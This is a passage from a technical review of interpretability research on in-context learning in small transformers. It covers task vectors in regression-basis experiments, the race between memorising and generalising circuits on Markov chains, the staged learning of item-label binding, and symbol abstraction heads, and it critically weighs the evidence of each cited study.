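| From another basis among $B_2$, $B_3$, $B_4$ | Error slightly lower or unchanged | Error much higher |
| $B_1$ in place of another basis, or the reverse | Error much higher | Error much higher |

The results at the third point are good evidence that later layers depend on the encoded basis. The model predicted better with the right average than on its own, and much worse with any wrong one.

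The inserted average comes from many prompts with different weights, so it can't contain the weights of the current prompt. A model that still predicts well must get them from a part of its computation that the patch did not change. The examples also stayed in the prompt, unlike in task vector prompting. The experiment therefore shows that the encoding affects behaviour, but not that it is sufficient for the task.

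The results at the second point are harder to interpret. In their online summary, Han and colleagues conclude from the patching that tasks in the same cluster share an algorithm. But if $B_2$, $B_3$ and $B_4$ lie in one cluster, their averages are probably almost the same, so swapping them should have little effect regardless of what the later layers can do. The stronger evidence for a shared algorithm is that the errors on the three bases were still well above what four-dimensional regression would give, and later fell together.

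### Whether encoding and decoding need each other

Han and colleagues suggest that encoding and decoding not only appear together but depend on each other. The timing can't establish this, because when two changes coincide, either could cause the other, or a third could cause both. Patching can't establish it either, because it shows that the trained model uses the encoding, but not how it came to do so.

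The evidence shows only roughly that the clusters separate when the error falls. The appendix that follows the clusters through every layer has maps for epochs 5, 20 and 100, and the separation first appears at epoch 20. The error on $B_1$ fell around epoch 10, so from these maps alone, the clusters could have formed shortly before or after that drop. Han and colleagues also found that the decodability score rose as the error fell during training, but a correlation between two curves doesn't reveal a short lag. The two versions of the paper also differ on when $B_1$ separates. It does so at the second point in the published text, but at the first point in an appendix to the first version.

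The two abilities are likely to arrive close together in this experiment because neither improves the model's predictions much without the other. The weights are random with an average of zero, so if the model can't yet fit weights to examples, its best prediction is zero whichever basis is active, and recognising the basis doesn't help. If it can't recognise the basis, it can't determine when to use a procedure meant for $B_1$. This supports a form of mutual dependence, but the dependence comes from the design of the task and need not hold elsewhere.

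*Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where recognizing the task helps the model earlier in training. The paper trains transformers on mixtures of regression families and other problems, and examines the long plateau early in training when the loss hardly moves. In one mixture, the weights of the linear problems averaged −0.5 and those of the quadratic problems averaged 0.5. During the plateau, the model's output closely matched the average function of whichever family the prompt came from. It could tell the families apart but could not yet fit the weights of the individual prompt. This could still fit the account of Han and colleagues, because the model was already using the family to choose an average, which is a crude form of decoding. But that reading supports only a weaker claim, that a model separates tasks once the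 distinction improves its answers and may learn the full procedure for each task much later.

Mittal and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing one ability and watching the other in their summary-vector transformers. They first added a training term that rewarded encoding the true latent task in the summary, but this did not improve performance, apart from small gains on a pattern-completion puzzle. They then replaced the part of the network that uses the summary with the correct formula, which for linear regression meant multiplying the inferred weights by the query. This greatly improved performance on unfamiliar data and effectively solved most of the tasks. The exception was regression on the outputs of a small neural network, where the latent task is that network's full set of weights, which is probably too hard to infer.

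So a model can have a good encoding and a poor decoder, although this mismatch appeared only on unfamiliar data. Han and colleagues' account could still be right, because they measured performance on the kind of problem used in training. But the mismatch is evidence against a general rule that a better encoding brings a better decoder.

The two groups also disagree about why ordinary transformers did about as well as the summary-vector models. Mittal and colleagues' explanation is that inferring the right latent task isn't enough. Han and colleagues suggest instead that both kinds of model learn the latent task, and their patching results support this for a choice among four bases. But when Mittal and colleagues searched their ordinary transformers for internal units they could change to produce the answers of a different latent task, they found none that worked. The same search succeeded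 with the summary vector. Most of their latent tasks involved more information than a choice among four, and an ordinary transformer may spread that much information over many positions.

### Other seeds and more bases

Nothing in the data made $B_1$ easier than the other bases, so chance must have decided which came first. Han and colleagues repeated the run with three other random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. In two runs, the error on one basis again fell separately from the other three. In the third, the errors on all four bases fell together, so a model doesn't have to learn one basis before the others. The plots for these repeats show only the errors, not whether the clusters in the third run also formed together.

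With six bases in 24 dimensions, learning took much longer. The model distinguished one basis after about 100 epochs, a second after about 200, and the other four only at about epoch 300. Han and colleagues infer that more tasks are harder to learn. But adding two bases also raised the number of input dimensions from 16 to 24, so a model that does not know the basis faces a harder regression problem as well as more bases to tell apart.

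The result looks at odds with the main finding of Kim and colleagues, that transformers learn task families faster when trained on several together. Their transformers took 35,600 steps to leave the plateau on linear regression when trained on it alone, but 1,900 when trained on six families together. For quadratic regression, the number fell from 17,100 to 2,400. The total number of prompts per step stayed the same, so each of the six families got only a sixth of them. Kim and colleagues attribute the speed-up to a structure the families share, which a model learns sooner when several tasks require it. They also report exceptions, such as sequences from random automata (simple rule-following machines), where mixing in other tasks did not shorten the plateau.

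The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of learning. Kim and colleagues measured how long a model takes to start using the examples at all, and several families can contribute to that. Han and colleagues measured how long it takes to tell bases apart, and bases that don't overlap share no active inputs for the model to learn from.

### Bases that overlap

Han and colleagues also trained a model on eight overlapping bases, four in one half of the 16 dimensions and four in the other half. The error fell steeply around epoch 5, along the same curve for every basis, and the hidden states split into two groups at about the same time. Within each group, the bases stayed mixed even after the model had converged.

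The two groups reflect the most important distinction, since knowing which half is active cuts the candidate weights from 16 to eight. Separating the bases within a half would narrow the candidates further, but by less. Han and colleagues suggest that instead of separating these bases, the model develops a shared procedure for the dimensions they have in common. They think related tasks in ordinary language may stay entangled for the same reason. However, the plot of this run covers only 50 epochs, and the six-basis model took about 300 to separate its last bases, so a longer run might have separated the overlapping bases too.

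*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some theory for how overlap affects learning. It analyses a much simpler model, with a single layer of linear attention, on regression tasks whose weights come from one of two overlapping subspaces (the equivalent of bases here). Each subspace has $r$ dimensions, and the total variance of the weights is 1. A direction in both subspaces has variance $1/r$ across the training data, while a direction in only one is active half the time and has variance $1/(2r)$. Kwon and colleagues prove that the model learns the shared directions first and the others rapidly afterwards. Most of the training time therefore goes to learning the shared directions, which supports Kim and colleagues' explanation for the shorter plateau.

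This may be why all the overlapping bases had the same steep drop in error, since a fast second phase would be hard to see on a plot. The match is loose, because the theory requires some directions that all the tasks share, and the two halves in the experiment had none in common. The theory also can't explain why tasks separate or fail to. The simplified model predicts

$$\hat y = v\, x^\top Q K^\top c, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

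where $v$, $Q$ and $K$ are learned weights that stay fixed after training. The model combines the examples into $c$ and then applies the same matrix to it in every prompt. It can learn which directions are useful overall, but it has no way to recognise a basis and switch procedures. Its error can fall in stages without any task encoding in the sense of Han and colleagues, so stages in a loss curve are not evidence of encoding on their own.

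### The mixture of regression families

The first experiments varied only the basis. During peer review, Han and colleagues also trained the same small transformer on an equal mix of four of the families that Kim and colleagues had used: linear, sparse linear, quadratic and leaky ReLU regression. A leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones by a fixed factor. The model learned every family except quadratic regression.

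The published paper gives conflicting accounts of what happened inside the model. Its main text reports that the families overlapped heavily in the intermediate layers, but an appendix describes them as clearly separated. The web page from the review period agrees with the main text. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports that the decodability score at layer 6 barely changed over training and that maps of the hidden states showed no separation in the middle layers. When attention heads were removed one at a time, the same heads affected linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU regression. These measurements make the report of overlap more credible, so the run should not count as another case in which tasks separated as performance improved.

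Han and colleagues attribute the overlap to a shared algorithm. Sparse linear regression is a special case of linear regression, and a model can solve a leaky ReLU problem by scaling the negative outputs back up and then treating the problem as linear regression. On this view, the model forms no distinct task vectors because one procedure works for all of these tasks.

That explanation covers most of the computation, but not how the model could tell linear prompts from leaky ReLU ones. It needs to do so because it should rescale negative outputs only in the leaky ReLU prompts. If it handles both families well, the information must be somewhere that the maps and the nearest-neighbour score did not pick up, perhaps in later layers or in a small part of the hidden state. Otherwise, the model is using a compromise that is slightly wrong for each family. Swapping the hidden states of linear and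 leaky ReLU prompts, as Han and colleagues did with the four bases, would help decide between these possibilities.

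## Markov-chain experiments: when a model forms a task vector and when it computes from the context

A model that predicts well from a prompt may have recognised a task from its training or worked out the pattern from the prompt alone. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers that could do either. The models formed a task vector when they recognised a known task, but normally used a circuit without one when they computed the answer from the prompt.

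### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose every day is either sunny or rainy. In climate A, tomorrow's weather matches today's 90% of the time, and in climate B it matches only 10% of the time. Both climates have as many sunny days as rainy ones in the long run, so they can be distinguished by counting how often consecutive days match, but not by counting sunny days.

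Gibson and colleagues used chains with $C = 10$ states, each defined by a table of 100 transition probabilities. They drew $K$ such tables at random before training and kept them fixed. Each training sequence was a new run of up to 256 states from one of these chains, and the model had to predict each next state without being told which chain had produced the sequence. The chain is the latent task, and $K$ is the task diversity. The transformers had two layers and hidden states with 64 entries.

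*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced this problem and found that four strategies describe the trained models' behaviour. A model can memorise the $K$ chains and identify which one generated the current sequence, or it can generalise by using only counts from that sequence. In either case, it can count single states or pairs of neighbouring states.

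The generalising strategies are simple formulas. Let $\mu$ be the current state, $n_\tau$ the number of times state $\tau$ has occurred among the $n$ states so far, and $m_{\tau\mu}$ the number of times $\tau$ has followed $\mu$, out of $n_\mu$ transitions from $\mu$. Then

$$\hat\pi^{\text{1-Gen}}(\tau) = \frac{n_\tau + 1}{n + C}, \qquad \hat\pi^{\text{2-Gen}}(\tau \mid \mu) = \frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{n_\mu + C}$$

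The added 1 and $C$ keep the estimates moderate when there are few counts. The memorising strategies instead average the stored transition probabilities $T^{(k)}$, weighting each chain by how probable it is given the sequence:

$$\hat\pi^{\text{Mem}}(\tau \mid \mu) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)\; T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}$$

1-Mem works out these weights from single states and 2-Mem from pairs. The strategies can disagree widely. Take four rainy days followed by four sunny ones, and a memorising model that knows only climates A and B:

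| Strategy | Reasoning | Chance of sun tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Four of the eight days were sunny | 50% |
| 2-Gen | Sun followed all three sunny days whose next day is known | 80% |
| 1-Mem | A and B are equally likely, so average 90% and 10% | 50% |
| 2-Mem | Six repeats and one change almost certainly mean A | 90% |

2-Mem needs very little data because it only has to choose from a list. In the ten-state problem with 128 chains, it came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needed about 10,000 to perform comparably. But 2-Mem fails on chains that are not on its list, and for those 2-Gen is the best possible strategy.

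### The encoder-pool-decoder circuit

To find out how the models carry out these strategies, Gibson and colleagues cut the connections between components one at a time. They replaced what one component passes to another with its average over many sequences, then measured how much the predictions changed. In models that used 2-Mem, the connections that mattered formed three stages:

1. The first attention layer brings the previous state to each position. The layer's position-by-position network, known as an MLP, then encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector $\lambda$.
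2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence.
3. A second MLP, the decoder $\psi$, combines the average with the current state to predict the next one.

In symbols,

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is the task vector. In long sequences from the same chain, it settles near one value while the current state keeps changing.

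The encoder $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. A linear encoder can only add a contribution from each state, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i) = u(s_{i-1}) + v(s_i)$. The average of such a sum depends only on how often each state occurs, so climates A and B would give the same $\varphi$. A nonlinear encoder can respond to the combination of states. For example, if it outputs 1 for a repeat and 0 for a change, $\varphi$ will be close to 0.9 in climate A and 0.1 in climate B. The first MLP is essential for computing this encoder because attention only takes weighted averages of linearly transformed vectors.

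A vector like this could hold either compressed pair counts or the probabilities of the stored chains. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to recover each kind of information from the task vectors, and compared the results with those from vectors optimised for each. When $K$ was small enough for the size of the hidden state, the decoders recovered the chain better from the task vectors than from vectors optimised for pair counts. The task vectors never had a comparable advantage for recovering pair counts, so they seem to encode which chain is likely. Yan and colleagues found something similar in transformers trained on only three tasks at a time. The hidden states mixed the learned task vectors, and as the context grew, the mixing weights closely followed the correct probabilities of the tasks.

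### The statistical induction head

In models that used 2-Gen, the first attention layer again brought in the previous state, but the second attended only to positions just after earlier occurrences of the current state, and averaged the states there. If today is sunny, for example, the model looks up every earlier day that followed a sunny day and calculates how often each kind of weather occurred on those days. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a statistical induction head, because it matches and copies like an ordinary induction head but returns frequencies instead of a single token.

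This circuit estimates only the probabilities that apply to the current state, so it doesn't need to identify the chain. After a sunny day, its output describes what follows sun in this sequence, not the climate as a whole. If someone moved that output to a rainy day in another sequence, it should still raise the probability of whatever follows sun in the first sequence, because it carries the answer for one state rather than the whole task.

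The two circuits also differ in what the model stores. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from a model's MLP neurons when it was memorising, but not when it was generalising from pairs.

### How the task vector develops

In a model trained on 64 chains, Gibson and colleagues found that the task vectors of different chains overlapped early in training and later formed separate clusters, much as the regression bases did in Han and colleagues' experiments. They also estimated how much information the vectors carry about the chain. The estimates rose during training towards $\log_2 K$ bits, which is the amount a vector carries if it always identifies one of $K$ equally likely chains.

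The 6-bit limit for 64 chains is calculated rather than measured. Gibson and colleagues left $K = 64$ out of their plot because its estimate fell late in training, which they attributed to the estimation method. They calculated the estimates from the encoder's outputs for each pair of states, assuming that the resulting task vectors follow a normal distribution.

Activation patching gives stronger evidence. Gibson and colleagues took the output of the second attention layer on a sequence from one chain and patched it into a run on a sequence from another chain. The model then predicted from the current state of the second sequence, using the first chain's transition probabilities. In the weather example, a model given a sequence from climate B that ends on a sunny day would predict more sun after receiving the vector for climate A.

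The swap is more decisive here than in a large language model. No attention layer comes after the task vector, so the decoder can't attend to the sequence. Its other main input carries only the current and previous states, so almost all its information about the chain comes from $\varphi$.

The same kind of swap worked on models that used 1-Mem, at the output of the first attention layer. Task vectors therefore appear when a model memorises, whether it counts pairs or single states. The three-stage circuit is a simplification, though. With 64 and 128 chains, swapping still changed the predictions, but a model restricted to that circuit's connections performed poorly and needed many more connections to recover.

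### A race between circuits

All the models began close to 1-Gen. What they learned next depended on the number of chains:

| Number of chains | Course of training | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | 1-Gen, then 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem | Forms early and stays |
| Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 | 1-Gen, a jump to 2-Gen, then a slow drift to 2-Mem | Forms late, as memorising takes over |
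| Above an estimated 7,000 | 1-Gen, then a jump to 2-Gen | None expected |

Raventós and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers trained on few regression tasks memorise them, while those trained on many can solve new ones (as described in Turnbull and Simon, 2026, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*). One explanation is that a model without the capacity to store all the tasks has to generalise. The other is that more tasks take longer to memorise, which gives a generalising circuit time to form first.

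Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argued that memorising and copying from the context race each other in a one-layer network. They gave the network 100 labelled items, followed by one of the same items without its label. It could either memorise the label in its MLP or use attention to copy it from the context. Networks trained on more than about 10,000 different items copied instead of memorising. Near that number, runs did one or the other depending on the random seed.

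Their simplified model adds a score from the MLP to a score from attention. Early in training, the strength $w$ of the attention score changes as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the context, $\beta$ measures how selectively attention picks the matching item, and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1. The important quantity is $c_1$, the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. As the MLP memorises, $c_1$ shrinks and attention learns more slowly. If the MLP memorises everything first, $c_1$ reaches zero and copying never develops. The two parts share no weights, but they compete because each reduces the error that the other could learn from.

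Gibson and colleagues found the same pattern in Markov chains at a threshold of about 94 chains ($K_1^*$). The 2-Gen circuit forms after roughly the same number of steps regardless of the number of chains, while memorising takes longer with more chains. At $K = 94$, they trained 64 models that differed only in random seed. Each model either developed the 2-Gen circuit fairly early or still lacked it after 50,000 steps.

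They then intervened on both the 2-Gen circuit and memorisation. To slow the 2-Gen circuit, they made the first layer learn to attend to the previous state at a tenth of the original rate, and trained for longer to compensate. This roughly doubled $K_1^*$. To speed up memorisation, they gave the decoder a signal that identified the true chain, which raised $K_1^*$ about tenfold.

Slowing the circuit is the cleaner test because it changes neither the size of the network nor what the network can compute, so a pure capacity limit would not have moved. The identifying signal not only speeds up memorising but also removes the main weakness of 1-Mem, that single-state counts can't tell many chains apart. Part of the tenfold shift may therefore have come from more accurate memorising.

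### Why the generalising circuit appears suddenly

The outcome of the race is so clear-cut partly because the 2-Gen circuit forms abruptly, since its two halves are of little use separately. The second layer can match the current state with earlier ones only if the first layer has brought in the previous state, and bringing it in helps little unless the second layer uses it for matching.

Gibson and colleagues studied this in a simplified transformer with one number for each half of the circuit: $\delta$ for attention to the previous state and $\beta$ for matching. The circuit's main benefit depends on the product $\beta\delta$, which barely changes when both numbers are close to zero. Two small statistical biases, which a rough analysis misses, explain why training still moves both numbers in the right direction. For example, a chain returns to the state it was in just before the current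 one slightly more often than expected from its overall state frequencies, so attending to the previous state helps a little. Both numbers grow slowly until they are large enough for the loss to drop steeply.

The theory predicts that for sequences of fixed length $N$, the circuit forms in time proportional to $N / \log N$. The prediction held in the simplified transformer and in a more standard one trained by plain gradient descent. It failed with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing token order that the main models also used. The theory therefore explains the sudden drop, but not its exact timing in the models that had the thresholds.

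### Why generalisation can fade

Between the two thresholds, a model first generalises to new chains and later loses much of that ability. The model is trained only for accuracy on the $K$ known chains, where 2-Mem does better, so 2-Mem eventually takes over even though it forms more slowly. The task vector appears while performance on new chains is getting worse.

Gibson and colleagues propose that above a second threshold, $K_2^*$, memorising never takes over. They measured the time from the jump to 2-Gen until the training loss fell below what 2-Gen can achieve. This delay grew with $K$ roughly as $(K_2^* - K)^{-2}$, which gives a $K_2^*$ of about 7,000. They also found that models trained on more than about 256 chains memorised only some of them. If that share kept falling in a straight line, it would reach zero at about 5,000 chains. Both estimates are extrapolated from runs in which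 the models did memorise.

Gibson and colleagues attribute $K_2^*$ to limited capacity. To test this, they built a network with only the encoder, the average and the decoder, and looked for the number of chains at which memorising stopped beating 2-Gen. This number rose roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to about 100 entries. A deeper encoder made almost no difference, but removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the number about tenfold. It seems easy to identify a chain and much harder to turn its identity into the right 100 probabilities.

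The evidence for a permanent limit is weaker than the evidence for the race. Each of these networks trained for 400,000 steps, so the deeper decoders may have memorised faster without being able to store more in the long run. Each chain also supplies only $1/K$ of the training data. Yan and colleagues separated these factors in a related experiment, in which three common tasks made up 90% of the training data and a varying number of rare tasks shared the rest. With more rare tasks, their models relied more on statistics from the prompt. When they kept the amount of data per rare task constant, this shift disappeared over the range they could test. Widening the models from 32 to 512 entries only delayed the shift. They attribute it to too little data per task rather than too little capacity.

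*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) gives another reason to be careful about calling generalisation permanent. Its regression models trained on 256 and 512 tasks still generalised after 100,000 steps, but their predictions were approaching the memorising solution faster than the generalising one. A model that generalises at the end of a run may therefore still be on its way to memorising. This doesn't rule out a capacity limit, since both task counts could be below it.

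Turnbull and Simon argue that generalisation can appear and fade without any competing circuits. They analyse kernel regression, a method whose internal features don't change during training, on the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues. With more data, it learns increasingly complex parts of the memorising solution. The simple parts come first, and they nearly add up to the generalising solution. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the example inputs and outputs and $x_{L+1}$ is the query, the most important of these parts is proportional to

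$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} x_{L+1}$$

when the training tasks average to zero. This estimates the hidden weights from the prompt and applies them to the query. The more complex parts depend on finer details of the particular tasks in the training set and pull the prediction towards one of them.

On this account, the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger random sample looks more like the normal distribution it came from. Turnbull and Simon tested this idea on 12-layer transformers, all trained on 256 tasks. Models trained on ordinary random tasks generalised and then began to memorise, while models trained on tasks chosen to also match the normal distribution's fourth-order statistics generalised throughout training. So, at least for regression, the number of tasks alone does not determine whether a model generalises or memorises.

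The race still explains $K_1^*$ in Markov chains better than a gradual progression from simple to complex does. The gradual account does not obviously explain why runs with the same chains split into two groups, or why slowing one part of one circuit moves the boundary. The two accounts are harder to tell apart for the later fade, because both predict that memorisation develops last.

### When the same circuit generalises

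A task vector can represent a task the network hasn't memorised. When Gibson and colleagues gave the stripped-down network many chains and a task vector of at least about $C^2 = 100$ entries, it predicted new chains as well as 2-Gen does. A vector that size can hold the frequencies of all 100 pairs of states, and the decoder can look up the ones that apply to the current state. With few chains, the network still memorised them, even when the vector could hold all the frequencies.

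The full transformer could do this too. Gibson and colleagues forced its second attention layer to average evenly over the sequence, so it could not form an induction head. Once the hidden state had about 100 entries, the transformer again went through all four strategies, including 2-Gen. This shows that a task vector can support generalisation, but not whether a transformer that could form an induction head would learn to generalise this way.

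This requirement may help explain why the regression models of Yang and colleagues formed vectors for tasks that never repeated in training. Six regression weights fit easily into 64 entries, but the frequencies of 100 pairs do not. Whether a new task can have a task vector would then depend partly on how much information it takes to describe the task.

### From Markov chains to language models

As in the regression experiments, a model can predict well in context without forming a task vector. Among Gibson and colleagues' standard transformers, those that did best on new chains had none. Turnbull and Simon show this even more clearly with networks of fixed random features, in which training can't create any internal representation. One of these networks learned to solve new three-dimensional regression problems almost perfectly from just four carefully chosen training tasks.

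A large language model could use both methods, as the six-layer transformers that Yan and colleagues trained on Markov chains did. Removing the part of the hidden states that contained the task vectors eliminated all the improvement the models got from context on the common chains, but only 13% of the improvement on new ones. Removing a different, nearly perpendicular part eliminated almost all the improvement on new chains and 2% on the common ones. Internet text is probably more like this mixture of common and rare tasks than like $K$ equally common chains.

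Yan and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 12 public language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used familiar tasks, such as antonyms and English to French, and unnatural variants that altered the input or the answer. As the number of demonstrations grew, the hidden states for a familiar task moved towards that task's vector, while those for the variants stayed almost perpendicular to all the familiar tasks' vectors. This is consistent with language models handling known and new tasks differently, but Yan and colleagues did not intervene on these models. The variants could also have their own task vectors, pointing in other directions.

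The thresholds are unlikely to carry over to language models. When Park and colleagues made their transformer four times as wide, the number of chains needed for 2-Gen rose 16-fold, to 1,024. With only two states per chain, the model almost never reached 2-Gen, even with 2,048 chains. Larger models and simpler tasks both make memorising faster, so the balance in a language model depends on its size and data in ways that can't be predicted from ten-state chains.

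Markov chains also make the context unusually easy to summarise, because the next step depends only on the current state and the chain. Yan and colleagues tried a harder case in which the hidden task was a string of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens. To predict the next bracket, the model had to track all the earlier brackets, and its hidden states encoded that whole history instead of converging to one vector per task. Natural language also has such long-range dependencies, and a model may recognise a task that relies on them without compressing it into a single stable vector.

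## Symbol and label experiments: the stages by which a small model learns to infer a task

Prompts for language models usually show a task as separate pairs, such as countries and their capitals, rather than as one continuous sequence. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues trained a small transformer on prompts of this kind and tracked its attention during training. The model first ignored the examples, then used only their labels, and finally linked each label to its item.

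### A labelling problem that copying can't solve

The data contain 64 kinds of item and 32 labels. Each of three tasks assigns labels to the items at random, so an item usually has a different label in each task. A prompt shows four items with their labels under one task, then a query item that the model has to label under the same task. The query item doesn't have to appear among the examples, so an induction head would rarely find the right label to copy. To do well, the model has to memorise the labels of all three tasks during training and use the examples to work out which task applies.

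The transformer has two attention layers with one head each. A small classifier network then turns the vector at the query's position into a label. A prompt has nine positions, with items at 1, 3, 5 and 7, their labels at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the query at 9. If $p_{i,j}$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, three measures describe what each layer does:

- query to itself: $p_{9,9}$
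- query to labels: $p_{9,2} + p_{9,4} + p_{9,6} + p_{9,8}$
- labels to their items: $\tfrac14\,(p_{2,1} + p_{4,3} + p_{6,5} + p_{8,7})$

Each stage of training has its own combination of high values:

| Stage | Accuracy | High in layer 1 | High in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the context | 30–40% | Query to itself | Query to itself |
| Reads only the labels | About 75% | Query to labels | Query to itself |
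| Binds items to labels | 100% | Labels to their items | Query to labels |

In the first stage, the model has learned the query's three possible labels but does not identify which task applies, so its accuracy is about one third. In the third stage, the first layer merges each item with its label, as in an ordinary induction circuit, and the second layer brings the merged pairs to the query. The attention measures shifted at the same points in training where accuracy jumped.

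Minegishi and colleagues also trained networks that could use only one stage's attention patterns. Each levelled off at the accuracy of that stage, which is good evidence that the attention patterns set the limit. A network restricted to the third stage's patterns from the start reached 100% accuracy in a single jump. A model therefore doesn't need to go through the earlier stages to reach the last one, although an unrestricted model does go through them.

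### What the labels alone reveal

A model can improve by reading labels without knowing which items they belong to, because the labels alone can rule out some tasks. Suppose task A labels a cat red and a dog blue, while task B labels the cat blue and the dog green. The query is the cat, which is not among the examples, so the answer is red or blue. If blue appears among the examples' labels, the model can rule out task B, where only the cat is blue, and answer red.

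Minegishi and colleagues calculated how far this method can go in a simpler version with two tasks. Within each task, every item has its own label, and no item has the same label in both tasks. The prompt never repeats an item. Let $K$ now stand for the number of kinds of item. The four examples come from the $K-1$ kinds other than the query. Exactly one of those carries the giveaway label, which is the label the query would have under the other task. The probability that it appears is

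$$p = 1 - \frac{\binom{K-2}{4}}{\binom{K-1}{4}} = \frac{4}{K-1}$$

When the giveaway label appears, it determines the answer. Otherwise the model guesses between two labels, so its accuracy is $p + (1-p)/2$, where $p$ is the probability that the giveaway appears. With eight kinds of item, there are 35 ways to choose the four examples, and 15 of them leave out the giveaway, so $p = 20/35 = 4/7$ and the accuracy is $11/14$, or about 0.79. The accuracy falls to 0.63 with 16 kinds and 0.56 with 32. Networks restricted to the second stage's attention patterns matched the formula closely in all three cases.

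The paper's formula correctly leaves out only one item besides the query. The appendix defines $p$ as the chance that at least one of the query's two possible labels appears among the examples, but the correct label belongs only to the query, so only the other one can appear. Leaving out two items besides the query would wrongly give $\binom{K-3}{4}$ in the numerator. The formula also gives the best result any method can achieve from the labels alone, because a set of labels that includes neither of the query's possible labels is equally likely under both tasks.

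The formula doesn't explain the 75% in the main experiment, which has three tasks and twice as many items as labels. Because a label can belong to several items, seeing it doesn't always rule a task out. The labels can still be informative if the random assignment gives some labels to more items in one task than in another.

The second stage may help explain a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that replacing the labels in a language model's prompt with random ones often reduced accuracy only slightly. When Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels among the four examples, their model's accuracy on these prompts rose as the label-reading stage began. Shuffling wouldn't affect a model that reads only the labels. The idea that a similar circuit makes large models tolerate random labels is still a guess.

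Not every model goes through all three stages. With 128 or 256 kinds of item, the model jumped from the first stage to the third, as expected from the formula, because labels alone help very little when there are that many kinds. When the items were noisier or some were much more common than others, memorising their labels became harder, and the model tended to skip the first or second stage. When one task was much more common than the others, the model memorised that task first, and the rarer tasks went straight to the third stage.

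### Abrupt changes behind a smooth curve

The clear steps in accuracy disappeared when the model had two or more heads per layer. In the two-head model, one head kept the first stage's pattern while the other ended with the third's. A single head has to lose one pattern to adopt the next, but with two heads the classifier can keep using memorised labels from one while the other changes, which probably smooths the accuracy curve.

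The second head still changed abruptly around step 30,000, when it showed the label-reading pattern of the second stage, but accuracy did not jump at the same time. Models with four or five layers also improved smoothly, although their first two layers ended up with the same final circuit.

Averaging over many abilities can also hide sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these changes by splitting the loss both by individual example and by the direction in which the weights moved. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but only the split by direction also identified the skill of carrying a digit. They found hidden breakthroughs in English language modelling as well.

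So a gradual curve for a large language model could come from either sudden or gradual changes inside it. Some circuits do form gradually. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) compared ordinary training with a variant that produced far fewer induction heads. In the variant, the matching behaviour typical of induction heads developed over 1,800 steps without the usual sudden jump, and the model could still learn in-context tasks that go beyond copying. Checkpoints of larger models, such as Pythia, can show which pattern their heads follow.

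Minegishi and colleagues did their own check on a larger network, the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, but had only the finished model. They gave it two labelled film reviews and a third to classify. Attention from the labels to their reviews was strongest in early layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was strongest in middle and later layers. This order matches the small model's final circuit, but the researchers averaged attention over all the heads in each layer and did not intervene to test whether it affected the answer.

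They connect their circuits with task vectors only in their discussion. They neither extracted a vector nor moved one to another prompt, so their experiments show how a model comes to infer a task but not whether it stores the task in a transferable form. The natural place to look for a task vector would be the output of the second attention layer at the query's position, because it combines information from all the pairs just before the classifier, much like the averaged vector that Gibson and colleagues swapped successfully in their Markov-chain models.

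### Rules about arbitrary symbols

Unlike the labelling problem, a rule about patterns doesn't require the model to memorise the possible answers. After "cup tree cup", which follows the rule ABA, the sequence "lamp fish" should continue with "lamp". After "cup tree tree", which follows ABB, it should continue with "fish". Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters, on prompts with one such example and one query. Every prompt used newly drawn tokens, so in the basic version no token indicated which rule applied.

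The models inferred the rule with three heads in layer 1, which Li and Webb call symbol abstraction heads. At the example's third token, these heads attended to the earlier token that matched it, which is the first token under ABA and the second under ABB. Their output depended mainly on which rule applied and hardly on the tokens themselves. To test this, Li and Webb patched the heads' outputs between examples that ended in the same token but followed different rules, and the models' predictions moved towards the other rule.

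The model applies the rule at the last position of the prompt. In early layers, the hidden state there holds the two query tokens in separate subspaces, one for each role. Later layers appear to rotate these subspaces depending on the rule, which moves the correct token to where the model reads its output. Li and Webb trained a classifier on one rule and tested it on the other. In layers 0–4, the classifier always tracked a token's role (A or B), and from layer 7 onwards it always tracked whether the token was the right answer, with a gradual change in between. These results show that information about roles turns into information about the answer. The evidence for a rotation is weaker because it comes from classifiers and plots of the hidden states, and Li and Webb did not intervene on the rotation itself.

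### Which training data produce a rule vector

To compare training conditions, Li and Webb averaged the hidden state at the example's third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB. On a new ABA prompt, they then replaced one average with the other at every layer $\ell$:

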